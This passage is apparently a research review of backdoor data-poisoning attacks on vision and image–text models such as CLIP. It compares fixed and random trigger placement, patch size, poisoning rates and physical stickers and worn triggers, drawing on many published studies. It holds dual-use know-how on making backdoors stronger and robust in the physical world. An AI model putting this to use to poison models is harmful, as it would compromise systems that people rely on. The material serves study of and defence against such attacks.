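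A separate experiment suggests that the number of poisoned images matters more than the poisoning rate. With the patch fixed in the corner, Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned images at 300 and varied the dataset from 50,000 pairs to 3 million. The poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%, but the strength of the attack hardly changed. With 75 poisoned images, the attack held up until the dataset reached a million pairs and weakened at two and three million. Each model trained on its full dataset 30 times, so it processed every poisoned image 30 times regardless of the dataset's size. Adding clean pairs only put more ordinary training between those repetitions.

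This test used only fixed placement. A detector for randomly placed patches may be harder to maintain among many clean images. If so, the crossover would move to a higher number of poisoned examples as the dataset grows. The 75-image result shows that a backdoor with few poisoned examples can weaken as the dataset grows even when placement is fixed.

### Patch size and model size

Carlini and Terzis also varied the size of the patch, using 75 poisoned images. A 2×2 patch did not work. The attack began to succeed at 4×4, which is 0.03% of the image area, and improved significantly up to 16×16. Larger patches were not significantly better, and the score may have fallen at 32×32.

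The paper does not state the placement used in this test, but it was probably fixed. In the placement test, a 16×16 patch at random positions scored near 0 with 75 images, so a size test with random placement would have shown almost no effect at that size. The finding that size hardly matters beyond 16×16 therefore shouldn't be applied to randomly placed patches. With random placement, a larger patch would overlap more with patches at nearby positions in other training images, so extra size could matter more.

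Larger image–text models learned the backdoor more reliably. Models with 1 million parameters never learned it. Runs with 5 million parameters had scores as different as 0.3 and 5.4, while every run with 30 million scored between 5.1 and 5.9. The larger models were more accurate on ordinary images, so making a model larger to improve its accuracy also helps an attacker.

The paper again omits the placement, as well as the number of poisoned images. Fixed placement had scored 2.5 with 75 images and improved only slightly with more, so scores above 5 look more like random placement. If so, the smallest model may have failed because it could not learn to detect a patch anywhere in the image, and it might have learned to detect one in a fixed corner. If the placement was fixed, this explanation has no support, and the scores in the two tests are hard to reconcile.

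### Later attacks on CLIP

Several groups have since backdoored similar models, usually testing each attack with one poisoning rate and one placement. Bansal and colleagues poisoned 1,500 images of Conceptual Captions, the highest number in the placement test, and reached an ASR of 99.94% with a visible patch and a ResNet-50. The ASR was 83.58% when they put the trigger only on images whose real captions mentioned the target, a banana. They also showed that an attacker can backdoor a CLIP model already trained on 400 million pairs by fine-tuning it.

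Huang and colleagues used a 16×16 patch of alternating black and white pixels and had access to 2.3 million of the 3 million pairs, because many web addresses had expired. Their results for the two image networks were:

| Image network | Attack | Poisoning rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Changed captions | 0.01% | 100.0% |
| ResNet-50 | True captions | 0.07% | 95.0% |
| ViT-B/16 (a transformer) | Changed captions | 0.1% | 99.8% |
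| ViT-B/16 (a transformer) | True captions | 0.07% | 19.0% |

The 100% in the first row is twice what Carlini and Terzis reported at the same rate. Placement could explain part of the gap, but so could other differences in training. Huang and colleagues used a different optimiser, a higher learning rate, and poisoned captions that followed the templates used in zero-shot classification, which should make the target easier to hit. Their figures confirm that a patch can control a CLIP model's predictions at very low poisoning rates. The figures are not split by placement, so they are not evidence for or against the crossover.

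These results may not carry over to commercial image–text models, which learn from far more data and are much more accurate. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the models in the first two rows classified about 17% of clean images correctly, and the model with the visible patch in *CleanCLIP* classified 19% correctly. Carlini and Terzis's size test suggests that larger models are easier to backdoor, but it covers only models with up to 30 million parameters.

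Newer papers that state the placement often use a fixed one. *BadCLIP++* (2026) describes its BadNets comparison attack as a fixed patch of random noise in the corners of the image. *DetectViT* (2026) tests a defence against BadCLIP, an attack that puts an optimised 32×32 patch in the centre. The CLIP model in that test is a transformer that divides a 224×224 image into tokens of 32×32 pixels, so the central patch fills the middle token exactly. Only 49 of the 37,249 possible positions align the patch with a token in this way, so the result for this attack is weak evidence about randomly placed patches.

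### Would a transformer show the same crossover?

The little evidence available suggests that random placement might catch up with fixed placement later in a transformer than in a ResNet. Huang and colleagues searched a coarse grid for the lowest poisoning rate that still gave a high ASR, and the rate they chose for the transformer was ten times the rate for ResNet-50. With true captions at the same rate, the transformer's ASR was 76 points lower. A randomly placed patch may also be misaligned with the token grid, while one in the upper left corner stays aligned unless cropping shifts it. Fixed placement should therefore have a larger initial advantage in a transformer than in a ResNet.

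It may also leave more to gain from varying the position. Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer classifier, without captions, on ImageNet with a BadNets patch the size of one token. The ASR was 99.93% at the training position but averaged 1.17% over all 196 tokens. Success at the trained token alone would give an average of 0.51%, so the backdoor barely worked anywhere else. The study's general poisoning rate for ImageNet was 1%, a hundred times the rate at the crossover, yet the model did not learn to detect the patch across the whole image. The study did not train the same plain patch at random positions, so it does not show whether random placement works better.

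### Fixed and random patches in visual question answering

*Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (Walmer, Sikka and colleagues, 2021) compares fixed and random placement directly. Its models answer questions about a picture. A backdoored model gives the attacker's answer only when the image contains a trigger patch and the question starts with the trigger word "consider".

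The researchers poisoned 1% of the training data and trained eight models per setting. A third of the poisoned examples had both triggers and the attacker's answer. The rest had only one trigger and kept the correct answer, so that the model would learn to give the attacker's answer only when both triggers were present. One patch was a plain magenta square, and the other was a pattern optimised to make the model's object detector detect purple flowers.

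| Patch | ASR, fixed in the centre | ASR, random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain square | 78.5% | 71.4% |
| Optimised pattern | 98.3% | 98.5% |

Random placement was seven points worse for the plain square and made no practical difference for the optimised pattern. With the plain square at random positions, the models also relied more on the trigger word. The word alone set off the backdoor in 36.8% of cases, compared with 22.7% when the plain square was central, so the models detected the presence or absence of the square less reliably.

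If the crossover depended only on the poisoning rate, random placement should have clearly outperformed fixed placement at 1%. The probable reason it didn't is that these models first process the image with an object detector whose weights stay frozen, so training cannot build a new detector for the patch. The model has to use the existing detector's output, which may change with the square's surroundings, while the optimised pattern produces a strong signal in most places. In a CLIP model trained from scratch, every layer of the image network can adapt to the checkerboard, and the crossover may require this.

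When Walmer and colleagues raised the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 10% with the patch in the centre, the plain square's ASR rose from 66.7% to 87.1%. They compared fixed and random placement only at 1%, so their data can't show whether the seven-point gap would shrink or reverse with more poisoned examples.

Patch size mattered more than it had in CLIP. The ASR of the plain square rose steadily from 64.8% when its side was 5% of the image's shorter side to 89.1% when it was 20%. In CLIP, Carlini and Terzis saw no significant gain beyond a 16×16 patch, whose side is 7% of the image's. The frozen detector is again a plausible reason, since it is more likely to detect a large object than a small one.

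### Self-supervised models without captions

In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) attacked models that learn from images alone. These models are trained to give similar vectors to two random crops of the same picture. The attacker adds a patch to a small fraction of the unlabelled training images, and the model then falsely detects the target category in many test images that contain the patch.

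Placement should have a stronger effect in these models than in CLIP, because the crops are usually smaller and the network learns from pairs of them. With 160×160 crops of a 224×224 image, a 16×16 patch in the centre is complete in every crop. A patch in the corner is complete in only one of the 4,225 possible crops, so both crops in a pair would almost never contain all of it. A randomly placed patch is complete in 48% of crops. Random placement should therefore work better than a fixed corner, even with few poisoned images, but worse than a fixed centre. This prediction is based on geometry, and the network might also learn from partial patches.

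### The cost of repeating the test

Repeating the full placement test would mean training 80 models. Carlini and Terzis report about 100 GPU-hours per model on Conceptual Captions, so the whole test would take about 8,000 GPU-hours. They thought it unnecessary for others to duplicate their experiments and recommended training a few models under the best settings they had found. Huang and colleagues followed this advice, which is sensible for studying detection but provides no new comparison of fixed and random placement.

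A smaller experiment could check the main claim by training eight models for each placement at 75 and at 1,500 poisoned images. This would require 32 models, or about 3,200 GPU-hours. Adding a patch fixed in the centre would raise the total to 48 models and would also test the cropping explanation. Reporting ASR alongside the z-score would show whether random placement, which has the better z-score, also causes more images to be misclassified.

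## Large sweeps over which fixed position works best

Most experiments with fixed placement tried only one position, usually a corner, so they can't show whether another would have worked better. Finding out requires a sweep, in which an experimenter trains a separate network for every combination of several settings, including the patch's position, and tests each network with the patch in the same place as in training.

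### Five positions, three datasets and four networks

Abad and colleagues trained more than 11,000 backdoored networks by their own count. For patch triggers they varied six settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Position | Four corners and the middle |
| Width of the patch | 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width |
| Colour | Black, white or green |
| Poisoning rate | 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% |
| Network | AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 or ResNet-152 |
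| Dataset | MNIST, CIFAR-10 or TinyImageNet |

They trained each combination five times. The exact count, 11,120, includes 320 networks whose triggers cover the whole image and therefore have no position. It also includes 1,200 MNIST networks with green triggers, although the paper says that green was tried only on the two colour datasets. Excluding both groups leaves 9,600 networks with a patch, or 1,920 combinations.

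The sweep used only solid squares in fixed positions, so it doesn't test checkerboards or show whether fixed placement works better than random placement. The patches were also small. A patch 8% of the image's width covers 0.64% of its area, and would be 2.6 pixels wide on an original CIFAR-10 photograph. Li and colleagues used a patch 3 pixels wide on the same photographs.

### Corners against the middle

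On MNIST and CIFAR-10, patches of 4% and 6% worked about equally well in all four corners and worse in the middle. For every network except AlexNet, the ASR in the middle was around 10%. The paper doesn't mention excluding images of the target class. If they were included, a network without a backdoor would score about the same, so most of these attacks probably failed completely. At 8%, position made no noticeable difference.

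TinyImageNet gave the opposite result. In the corners, the ASR was around 0% in most cases, and the highest that Abad and colleagues mention there is 40%, for a green patch of 8%. In the middle, the backdoor worked with all three colours.

Patch size often determined whether a backdoor worked at all. With a black patch in the bottom-right corner of CIFAR-10 images and a poisoning rate of 1%, widening the patch from 6% to 8%, which increases its area by 78%, raised ResNet's ASR from 40% to more than 90%. For GoogLeNet with a black patch at the top right, larger patches raised ASR from about 10% to more than 80%.

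Colour mattered where it determined contrast. Black patches had a low ASR in the corners of MNIST images, where the pixels are already 0. Stamping a black patch there changes nothing, so the poisoned image is an ordinary digit with the wrong label, and the network has no trigger to learn. White patches worked in the same corners. In the middle, where the patch overlaps the digit, both colours needed a width of 8%. A checkerboard would avoid the problem in the corners because it contains both colours, so some of its cells stand out against either a black or a white background.

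The finding about the middle of CIFAR-10 images also depends on the patch's colour. Small black and white patches did worst there, failing on three of the four networks, but small green ones worked. When Abad and colleagues later tested defences, they used the CIFAR-10 patch with the highest ASR, which was a green 8% patch in the middle.

### Do centred objects explain the difference?

Abad and colleagues suggest that the results differ between datasets because of where the objects are in the images. MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 objects are usually centred, so a patch in the middle covers the most important part of the image. Objects in TinyImageNet are often off-centre, so a patch in the middle would interfere less.

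This could explain why the middle wasn't a bad position on TinyImageNet, but it doesn't explain why the corners failed. An off-centre object doesn't usually fill all four corners, and a patch in an empty corner should be as easy to see as it is on CIFAR-10. A shortage of poisoned images is also an unlikely cause. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, so a poisoning rate of 0.5% gives the target class as many poisoned images as genuine ones, and a rate of 2% gives it four times as many. On CIFAR-10, a rate of 2% gives it only a fifth as many.

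Koffas's (2021) master's thesis at TU Delft, *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks*, makes the explanation harder to accept. Some of its triggers worked best in the middle of CIFAR-10 images, which Koffas attributes to the images having most of their features there. In the larger sweep, Koffas and co-authors use the same fact about CIFAR-10 to explain why the middle was worst. If centred objects can explain either result, they can't be used to predict which one will occur.

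Image size is another possible explanation, because it changed with the dataset. Abad and colleagues enlarged MNIST images to 64 pixels, CIFAR-10 images to 128 and TinyImageNet images to 224. ResNet, GoogLeNet and VGG shrink an image by a factor of about 32 before their final layers, which leaves maps of roughly 2×2, 4×4 and 7×7 cells. If a patch affects its own cell and the cells next to it, a corner patch affects all of a 2×2 map, a quarter of a 4×4 map and 8% of a 7×7 map, while a patch in the middle of a 7×7 map affects 18%. A corner patch would then have little influence on the final layers for the largest images. This hypothesis is easy to test by enlarging CIFAR-10 images to 224 pixels and checking whether corner patches start to fail.

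As part of the sweep, Abad and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a prediction, on CIFAR-10 networks trained with a black patch at the top left. When the patch was present, the highlighted area moved towards it in GoogLeNet, ResNet and VGG. They did not make these maps for TinyImageNet, where the maps could have shown whether the networks failed to detect a corner patch or detected it but gave it too little weight.

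### What frozen layers do to the result

Abad and colleagues used networks pretrained on ImageNet and kept most layers frozen. In ResNet, VGG and GoogLeNet, they retrained only the last layer and the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale and shift each filter's output. The results therefore show where existing ImageNet filters preserve enough of a small square for the remaining layers to use. If all the layers were trained, the good and bad positions might be different.

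When Abad and colleagues retrained only AlexNet's last layer, the ASR was nearly 0%. They then unfroze the network layer by layer, and the ASR rose sharply once all the fully connected layers could change. They used that setup for most of the sweep. On TinyImageNet, they also unfroze some convolutional layers, which cut AlexNet's accuracy on clean images from about 46% to 22%.

They conclude that AlexNet resists backdoors better than the other networks. They suggest its smaller capacity and its dropout layers, which randomly switch off units during training, as possible reasons, though they are not certain about dropout. AlexNet also has no batch-normalisation layers. When they froze everything but the last layer, training could change only that layer in AlexNet, but in the other three networks it could also change the scale of filters throughout, through batch normalisation. This unequal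 treatment may explain part of AlexNet's apparent resistance.

AlexNet also reversed the order of positions. On CIFAR-10, small patches in the middle of the image failed on the other three networks, but AlexNet reached a high ASR only with patches in the middle. Its fully connected layers take a flattened feature map, so retraining them could have produced weights specific to that position. This doesn't explain why they didn't learn the corners equally well.

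Differences between positions could come from the background, because moving the patch also changes what lies beneath and around it, as the black patches on MNIST show. Some backgrounds would be harder than others even for a network that ignored location. Abad and colleagues interpret the differences as a sign that the networks use absolute location, which networks can do, but these results don't require that explanation.

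### One fixed square against random squares

Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, ran an earlier and smaller sweep. It includes random placement but only one fixed position, so it can't rank positions. The trigger was a black square 22 pixels wide, either 22 pixels from the top and left edges or at random places. They trained three networks, all of which had already learned from ImageNet, on CIFAR-10 and on Flowers, a collection of about 4,200 photographs of five kinds of flower. The ASRs are averages over all the possible target classes:

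| Dataset and network | Fixed position | Random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers, ResNet-50 | 75% | 64% |
| Flowers, NasNet | 65% | 58% |
| Flowers, NasNet-Mobile | 33% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 74% | 61% |
| CIFAR-10, NasNet | 74% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, NasNet-Mobile | 67% | 43% |

The fixed square was better in all six comparisons, by 7 to 24 points. The smaller gaps are uncertain. For the fixed square on Flowers with ResNet-50, the paper reports average ASRs of 72%, 75% and 82% in three experiments, so changes in the training runs or settings can shift an average by as much as 10 points. But the fixed square is unlikely to have been better in all six comparisons by chance alone.

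The attacker replaced 10% of the target class with poisoned images, which on CIFAR-10 is about 300 images, or 1% of the training set. That many were enough for random placement to match fixed placement in the CLIP models of Carlini and Terzis, and the randomly placed butterfly of Xiang and colleagues needed only half as many to work. Random placement may have done worse here because the trigger was a black square. Photographs contain many dark areas, and a network can tell the square from them more easily if it is always in the same place, whereas a butterfly is distinctive anywhere. When Truong and colleagues varied the poisoning rate for one network and target class, the randomly placed square needed more poisoned images than any other trigger, and reached only moderate success even at rates they considered impractical.

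### A square and a line with the same number of pixels

In the thesis, Koffas compared three positions on CIFAR-10 with much larger triggers and at most 100 poisoned images out of 50,000. Besides squares, the sweep included horizontal lines with the same number of pixels. For one small convolutional network, the average ASRs over different training lengths and numbers of poisoned images were:

| Trigger | Bottom right (line: bottom) | Middle | Top left (line: top) |
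|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 square | 64.4% | 61.2% | 64.0% |
| 17×17 square | 87.3% | 94.7% | 87.0% |
| Line of 64 pixels | 71.6% | 76.1% | 69.7% |

The large square and the line worked best in the middle. The small square worked worst there, although it has as many pixels as the line. For ResNet-18, squares of every size worked slightly better in the middle, and the difference was clearest for the smaller ones.

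Two opposing effects could explain the reversal between the squares. The middle of a photograph usually has more detail than the corners, which could make a small patch harder to detect there. A 17×17 square covers 28% of the image and, in the middle, can hide much of the object, leaving the network less evidence for the true class. That would help the attacker even if the patch were no easier to detect there than in a corner.

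A simpler possible explanation for the line's higher average is that it changes more of the first layer's output. Koffas counted how many positions of a 3×3 filter touch each trigger. An 8×8 square affects (8 + 2) × (8 + 2) = 100 filter outputs, while a line 2 pixels high and 32 wide affects (2 + 2) × (32 + 2) = 136. The gap between these counts narrows for larger triggers, and so did the difference in ASR. But the count is the same wherever the trigger is placed, so it can't explain why the line worked well in the middle.

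Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains*, trained another 768 image classifiers. They put a square of random pixel values halfway along the top, bottom, left or right side of images from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. With changed labels and at least 300 poisoned images, the ASR was 100% at every position. With 25 poisoned images, the results differed by position. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, a patch on the left side reached a high ASR even at 4×4 pixels. When the poisoned images kept their true labels, the attack was much weaker on that dataset, and the bottom was the least effective position.

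### The same question in text and sound

Both Delft studies also varied the position of triggers in text and sound. In the thesis, a trigger made of a few unusual words added to film reviews worked worst at the end. Koffas explains that the program cut reviews off after 250 words, which sometimes removed the trigger before the text reached the network, much as cropping can remove a corner patch.

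Koffas and colleagues also used film reviews and found that the best position depended on the network. The end was again the worst place for a simple network that learned its own word vectors, but the best for one that used word vectors pretrained on a large body of text. When the trigger was a tone added to recordings of spoken words, the end worked best with an LSTM, a network that processes a recording in sequence, while position made no difference with a convolutional network. They suggest that the words may fall late in many recordings, which would lead the LSTM to give more weight to the end.

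In the thesis's audio experiments with one network, the average ASR was 76.2% with the trigger at the beginning, 78.2% in the middle and 75.8% at the end. The variances were around 400, so results for individual settings typically differed from these averages by about 20 points. Given that spread, the two-point advantage for the middle is hardly evidence that this position works better.

### Letting the model's attention choose the place

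An attacker can calculate a trigger position instead of comparing a few. In *ATTEQ-NN* (2022), Gong, Chen and colleagues use an attention network, which weights each part of an image by how much it contributes to the classification. They compute attention maps for many images from the target class and choose the map closest to the average. The pixels with the highest weights in that map become the trigger's mask. For a class such as deer, these might be the pixels where the antlers usually are. The mask is the same for every image, so the placement is still fixed, although the pixels need not form a square or even touch.

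On CIFAR-10, the choice of position is fairly coarse because the attention network produces an 8×8 map, which the attacker enlarges to 32×32 pixels. Each original cell corresponds to a 4×4 block, which has as many pixels as the default trigger.

Gong and colleagues compared their attack with several that use arbitrary positions. In three of these comparisons, the rival was BadNets, whose pattern is also arbitrary, TrojanNN, which computes a pattern that strongly activates a chosen unit in the network, or RobNet, which computes its pattern in a similar way and uses several positions. The middle columns and the last one give the ASR:

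| Dataset and poisoning rate | BadNets | TrojanNN | RobNet | ATTEQ-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 3% | 10.3% | 12.3% | 65.8% | 86.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 93.9% | 97.1% | 95.6% | 97.3% |
| Traffic signs, 0.3% | 22.0% | 25.6% | 26.8% | 90.9% |
| Traffic signs, 1% | 96.3% | 96.7% | 98.8% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 17.0% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 3% | 90.4% | 95.6% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

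ATTEQ-NN had a very large advantage at the lowest rates and almost none at the highest. But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of position, because ATTEQ-NN also changes the trigger's shape and alternates between improving the pattern and retraining the network, so that each adapts to the other. Gong and colleagues report that attention-based trigger generation raised the ASR by more than 10% in a separate test of the attack's components. That gain may also come partly from the shape, because the attention map determines both shape and position. A cleaner test would put the same square and pattern first in a corner and then where attention is highest.

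A plain patch might not benefit in the same way. Grad-CAM maps from Abad and colleagues showed that a clean GoogLeNet relied mostly on the centre and centre-right of CIFAR-10 images, yet small black and white squares placed in the middle failed on that network. The attacker in *ATTEQ-NN* controls the whole training process and can compute a pattern that works in a busy part of the image, which someone who can only add training images with a plain square can't do.

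Attention is a more obvious guide for placing adversarial patches, which depend on weaknesses already in an untampered model. *PatchMap* (2025) maps where such patches are most effective, and choosing their position raised their success rate by 8 to 13 percentage points. Backdoor training can make a model respond to a trigger at a position that was harmless before, so a map of weak spots in clean models may be a poor guide to where a backdoor works.

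### Why the sweeps don't produce a ranking

Ranking positions requires averaging over the other settings, so the ranking depends on which settings are included. In the thesis, the middle scored about 3 points lower than the bottom-right corner with the small square and about 7 points higher with the large one. Averaging the two sizes puts the middle ahead, 77.9% to 75.9%, but a sweep with only small squares would have put the corner ahead. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one setting depends on the value of another. In these studies, the effect of position depended on the patch's size, shape and colour, on the network and on the dataset.

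The same problem affects claims about which setting matters most. Abad and colleagues conclude that size matters more than the poisoning rate, while Koffas and colleagues call the poisoning rate the most influential setting. Abad and colleagues varied both the patch's area and the poisoning rate by a factor of four. Koffas and colleagues varied the area by a factor of nine and the number of poisoned images by a factor of 34. The wider range of poisoning rates that Koffas and colleagues tested could produce a larger difference, so the two conclusions may not conflict.

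Position can also appear unimportant when an attack is so strong or so weak that the ASR is 100%, or at chance, at every position. This may be why position hardly mattered for patches of 8% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and why Koffas and colleagues saw differences with 25 poisoned images but not with 300. A sweep's summary can hide differences too. In their summary table, Abad and colleagues give a position the top mark if at least one of the four networks had an ASR above 80%, even if the attack failed on the other three.

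A large sweep is useful for showing that a result holds across many settings. Corner patches failed on TinyImageNet with several colours, sizes and networks, so the failure is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. A sweep is much less useful for finding the cause, because image size, number of classes and content all changed with the dataset. An experimenter could separate these factors by keeping one dataset and one network, resizing the images, and comparing a corner with the middle at a poisoning rate where the attack succeeds about half the time. The two Delft-linked image sweeps can't be combined to compare more positions on CIFAR-10, because one tested the corners and the middle and the other tested only the midpoints of the sides.

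## Tests with printed and worn triggers in front of a camera

The sweeps compared patch positions that a program set to the exact pixel. An attacker who sticks a patch on a road sign, or wears one, chooses only its place on the sign or the body. Its position in the photograph depends on the camera, and distance, angle, lighting and framing change its size, shape and colour at the same time.

### What a camera changes

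In a simple model of a camera, an object facing the lens has a width of

width in pixels = focal length × real width / distance

where the focal length is also measured in pixels. Suppose it is 1,000, and a car approaches a sign that stands 2 metres to the right of the camera's line of sight. A sticker on the sign is 7.5 cm wide and shows a 3×3 checkerboard.

| Distance to the sign | Width of the sticker | Width of one cell | Sticker's distance from the centre of the image |
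|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 3.75 pixels | 1.25 pixels | 100 pixels |
| 10 m | 7.5 pixels | 2.5 pixels | 200 pixels |
| 5 m | 15 pixels | 5 pixels | 400 pixels |

During this approach the sticker moves 300 pixels across the image and becomes four times as wide. At 20 metres a cell is barely wider than a pixel, so many pixels mix black and white and the pattern fades towards grey. A plain white sticker would keep more of its contrast at that distance. From 60 degrees to the side, the sticker looks half as wide but just as high.

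Printing and lighting alter a trigger's colours. *BadDepth* (2025), an attack on models that estimate distances from a single photograph, compensates by printing a white patch, photographing it and using the recorded colour as the new trigger. Repeating these steps brings the trigger in the training images closer to what a camera will record.

### A sticker that stays on the sign but moves in the frame

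A printed or worn trigger has two positions, one on the object and one in the camera frame, and either can stay fixed while the other varies. The stickers that Gu and colleagues put on traffic signs had a fixed position on the sign, but their position in the frame varied.

Their network, Faster R-CNN, was well suited to this kind of trigger. It first proposes boxes that might contain a sign, then pools the features inside each box into a 6×6 grid before classifying them, a step missing from networks that classify the whole photograph. A sticker at the bottom of a sign falls in the lower part of this grid wherever the sign is in the photograph, provided the box fits the sign well. The fully connected layers that follow could learn to depend on the sticker's position on the sign, but its position in the photograph hardly affects them.

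Gu and colleagues couldn't match the stickers to the angle of each sign because their data did not record it. Unlike the networks for handwritten digits, the backdoored networks had no first-layer filters that seemed dedicated to the trigger. Three groups of units in the last convolutional layer responded only when the sticker was present. Gu and colleagues think this was partly because the sizes and angles varied, so the network may have had to build up its detector over several layers.

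They then tried the attack on a real sign. They put a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, took a picture and removed the note. The network labelled the stop sign in the picture as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

That figure is the probability the network assigned to its answer for one photograph, not the attack's success rate. An attack that succeeds once in twenty attempts could still succeed on the first. Gu and colleagues don't report how a clean network classified the same picture. In their digital tests, a clean network misclassified about 19% of stop signs with a yellow square. The photograph shows that a backdoor trained on digital stickers can respond to a real one, but not how reliably.

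### A trigger fixed in the frame while the face moves

Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, studied the opposite case, using an existing backdoored face-recognition network whose trigger was a coloured square at a fixed place in the image. The faces varied in size and position, so the square covered part of some faces and missed others. Another research group had computed the square's pattern to suit the network, which makes it a stronger trigger than an arbitrary square.

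On 2,622 photographs of people the network knew, the unaltered trigger had an ASR of 89%. Pasquini and Böhme then shifted, rotated, resized and partly covered it. The ASR usually fell as the change grew, and shrinking the square lowered the ASR more than enlarging it did. Covering its inner or upper-left part lowered the ASR more than covering the same number of pixels elsewhere. But changes too slight for a person to notice never brought the ASR below 50%, so this backdoor was less fragile than the corner butterfly, which stopped working on most images when shifted by one pixel.

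The direction of the shift also mattered, as moving the square towards the centre of the image raised the ASR. The ASR peaked locally at shifts that were multiples of 8 pixels. Pasquini and Böhme suggest that JPEG compression might cause these peaks because it processes images in 8×8 blocks, but leaving out the final compression step never changed the ASR by more than 1.9 points in the shift tests. The network's pooling layers are another possible cause. After three layers that each halve the width and height, a shift of 8 pixels moves the pattern by exactly one cell, while other small shifts change its alignment with the grid.

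The attack seemed to work better when the square did not touch the face. A test without any trigger makes this much less convincing:

| Where the square would be | Accuracy of a clean network | Untriggered images that the backdoored network assigned to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of the face | 54% | 32% |
| On the edge of the face, but not the mouth | 98% | 3% |
| On the edge of the face and the mouth | 97% | 6% |

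The backdoored network assigned nearly a third of the images in the first row to the target with no square present. These photographs tend to show small faces, which even the clean network often failed to recognise, so the higher ASR may be due more to difficult photographs than to a good trigger position. Moving the trigger towards the centre brought no benefit in a second network, which estimated people's ages, so that result does not support a general rule about position either.

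Pasquini and Böhme printed the square, mounted it on a rigid board with a handle and asked eight volunteers to hold it up to a webcam. A red frame on the screen showed where to hold it, and the program captured the picture once the square matched the frame. The program also stamped a digital square at the same place on a picture of the same person. The printed and digital versions had similar success rates when shifted, rotated or resized by the same amount, although the network was usually less confident about the printed one.

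This is good evidence that digital shifts can predict what happens when someone holds a real trigger slightly out of place. It doesn't measure how accurately an attacker would place the trigger, because the red frame guided the volunteers and someone standing in front of a security camera would have no such help.

### Worn objects on and off the face

A worn object stays in roughly the same place on the body as the person moves. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested seven worn triggers: dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and earrings. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, 2,670 of them with a trigger, and retrained the last two layers of three face-recognition networks. Poisoned photographs made up 25% of the training data.

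With VGG16, six of the seven objects had an ASR of at least 98%. The earrings reached only 69%. To find out whether their position was responsible, Wenger and colleagues moved them digitally to the middle of the face and moved the sunglasses and bandana to the neck. They retrained the networks for each arrangement. Each cell gives the ASR on the face first and off the face second:

| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
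|---|---|---|---|
| Earrings | 99%, 69% | 98%, 58% | 100%, 86% |
| Bandana | 98%, 72% | 99%, 88% | 98%, 95% |
| Sunglasses | 99%, 81% | 100%, 73% | 95%, 100% |

Wenger and colleagues conclude that triggers perform poorly when they are not on the face, whatever the object. Their results for VGG16 and ResNet50 support this, but with DenseNet the bandana lost only three points when it was moved off the face, and the sunglasses did better on the neck than on the face.

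DenseNet's high success rates with triggers off the face came with many errors on clean photographs. With the bandana on the neck, its clean accuracy was 64%, compared with 94% on the face. Wenger and colleagues found that networks backdoored with off-face triggers tended to assign misclassified clean photographs to the target. They think the networks had learned to associate facial features in the poisoned photographs, instead of the object, with the target. Part of DenseNet's 95% success rate could therefore come from errors that would occur without a bandana. An attack that causes so many errors is also easier to notice.

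Wenger and colleagues retrained for every location, so their experiment, like the sweeps, compares how well different training positions work. It does not test whether a network trained with sunglasses on the face responds to sunglasses worn around the neck. Each object also appeared in more than one place during training, because training included mirroring, rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 10% of the image, or 22 pixels.

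The frozen layers may explain why the face mattered so much. They came from networks trained to recognise people, so their outputs probably carry more information about eyes and mouths than about earlobes or necks. The square beside the face in Pasquini and Böhme's study had an advantage because its pattern was computed to activate the network.

Wenger and colleagues also ran two smaller tests with images less like posed portraits. In one, they filmed volunteers with the bandana in a new setting, and the ASR was 95%. A face detector first cropped the faces from the video, which removed most of the variation in their position in the frame. In the other, they put a yellow smiley sticker on everyday objects such as mugs and backpacks, with 40 poisoned photographs for each of nine classes. The ASR was above 90% once poisoned photographs made up 10% of the training data. They didn't compare sticker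 positions.

An attacker may not need photographs of the real object, because networks trained on pictures with digitally added sunglasses or bandanas also responded to real ones that people wore.

When the trigger is an ordinary object, people wearing similar things can activate the backdoor by accident, a problem that a stamped pattern can avoid. More than half of 26 common accessories, including hats and headbands, activated the bandana backdoor at least half the time. For the sunglasses backdoor, the average activation rate was 20%. A printed checkerboard might cause fewer accidental activations on faces, but it would also be more conspicuous.

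### Training for changes in distance and angle

*Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2021) compared worn triggers in simple scenes, photographed from straight ahead, with worn triggers in complex scenes, where conditions such as angle, distance and lighting varied. The main trigger was a black square, 6 cm wide, on the attacker's forehead or chin.

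They trained one version of each network on ordinary poisoned photographs. For the other version, they gave each poisoned photograph a 50% chance of being altered in every round of training. The alterations changed its size by up to 20%, its angle, its rotation and its brightness, and added noise. Each cell gives the average ASR with ordinary training first and varied training second:

| Trigger | Simple scenes | Complex scenes |
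|---|---|---|
| Square on the forehead | 91%, 99% | 5%, 78% |
| Square on the chin | 87%, 97% | 10%, 75% |
| Triangle on the forehead | 96%, 97% | 11%, 82% |
| Black-framed glasses | 96%, 100% | 9%, 79% |

With ordinary training, the attack worked in simple scenes but rarely worked in complex ones. In a separate test with one target person and 50 poisoned photographs (about 0.5% of the data), the attack success rate in complex scenes was 90% with varied training and 15% without it.

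Each setting had only 20 photographs, so one photograph changes a result by five percentage points. Xue and colleagues repeated each attack with five target people, and with the square on the forehead and varied training, the ASR in complex scenes ranged from 65% to 90%. But the gap between the two kinds of training is too large and consistent for these differences to explain it.

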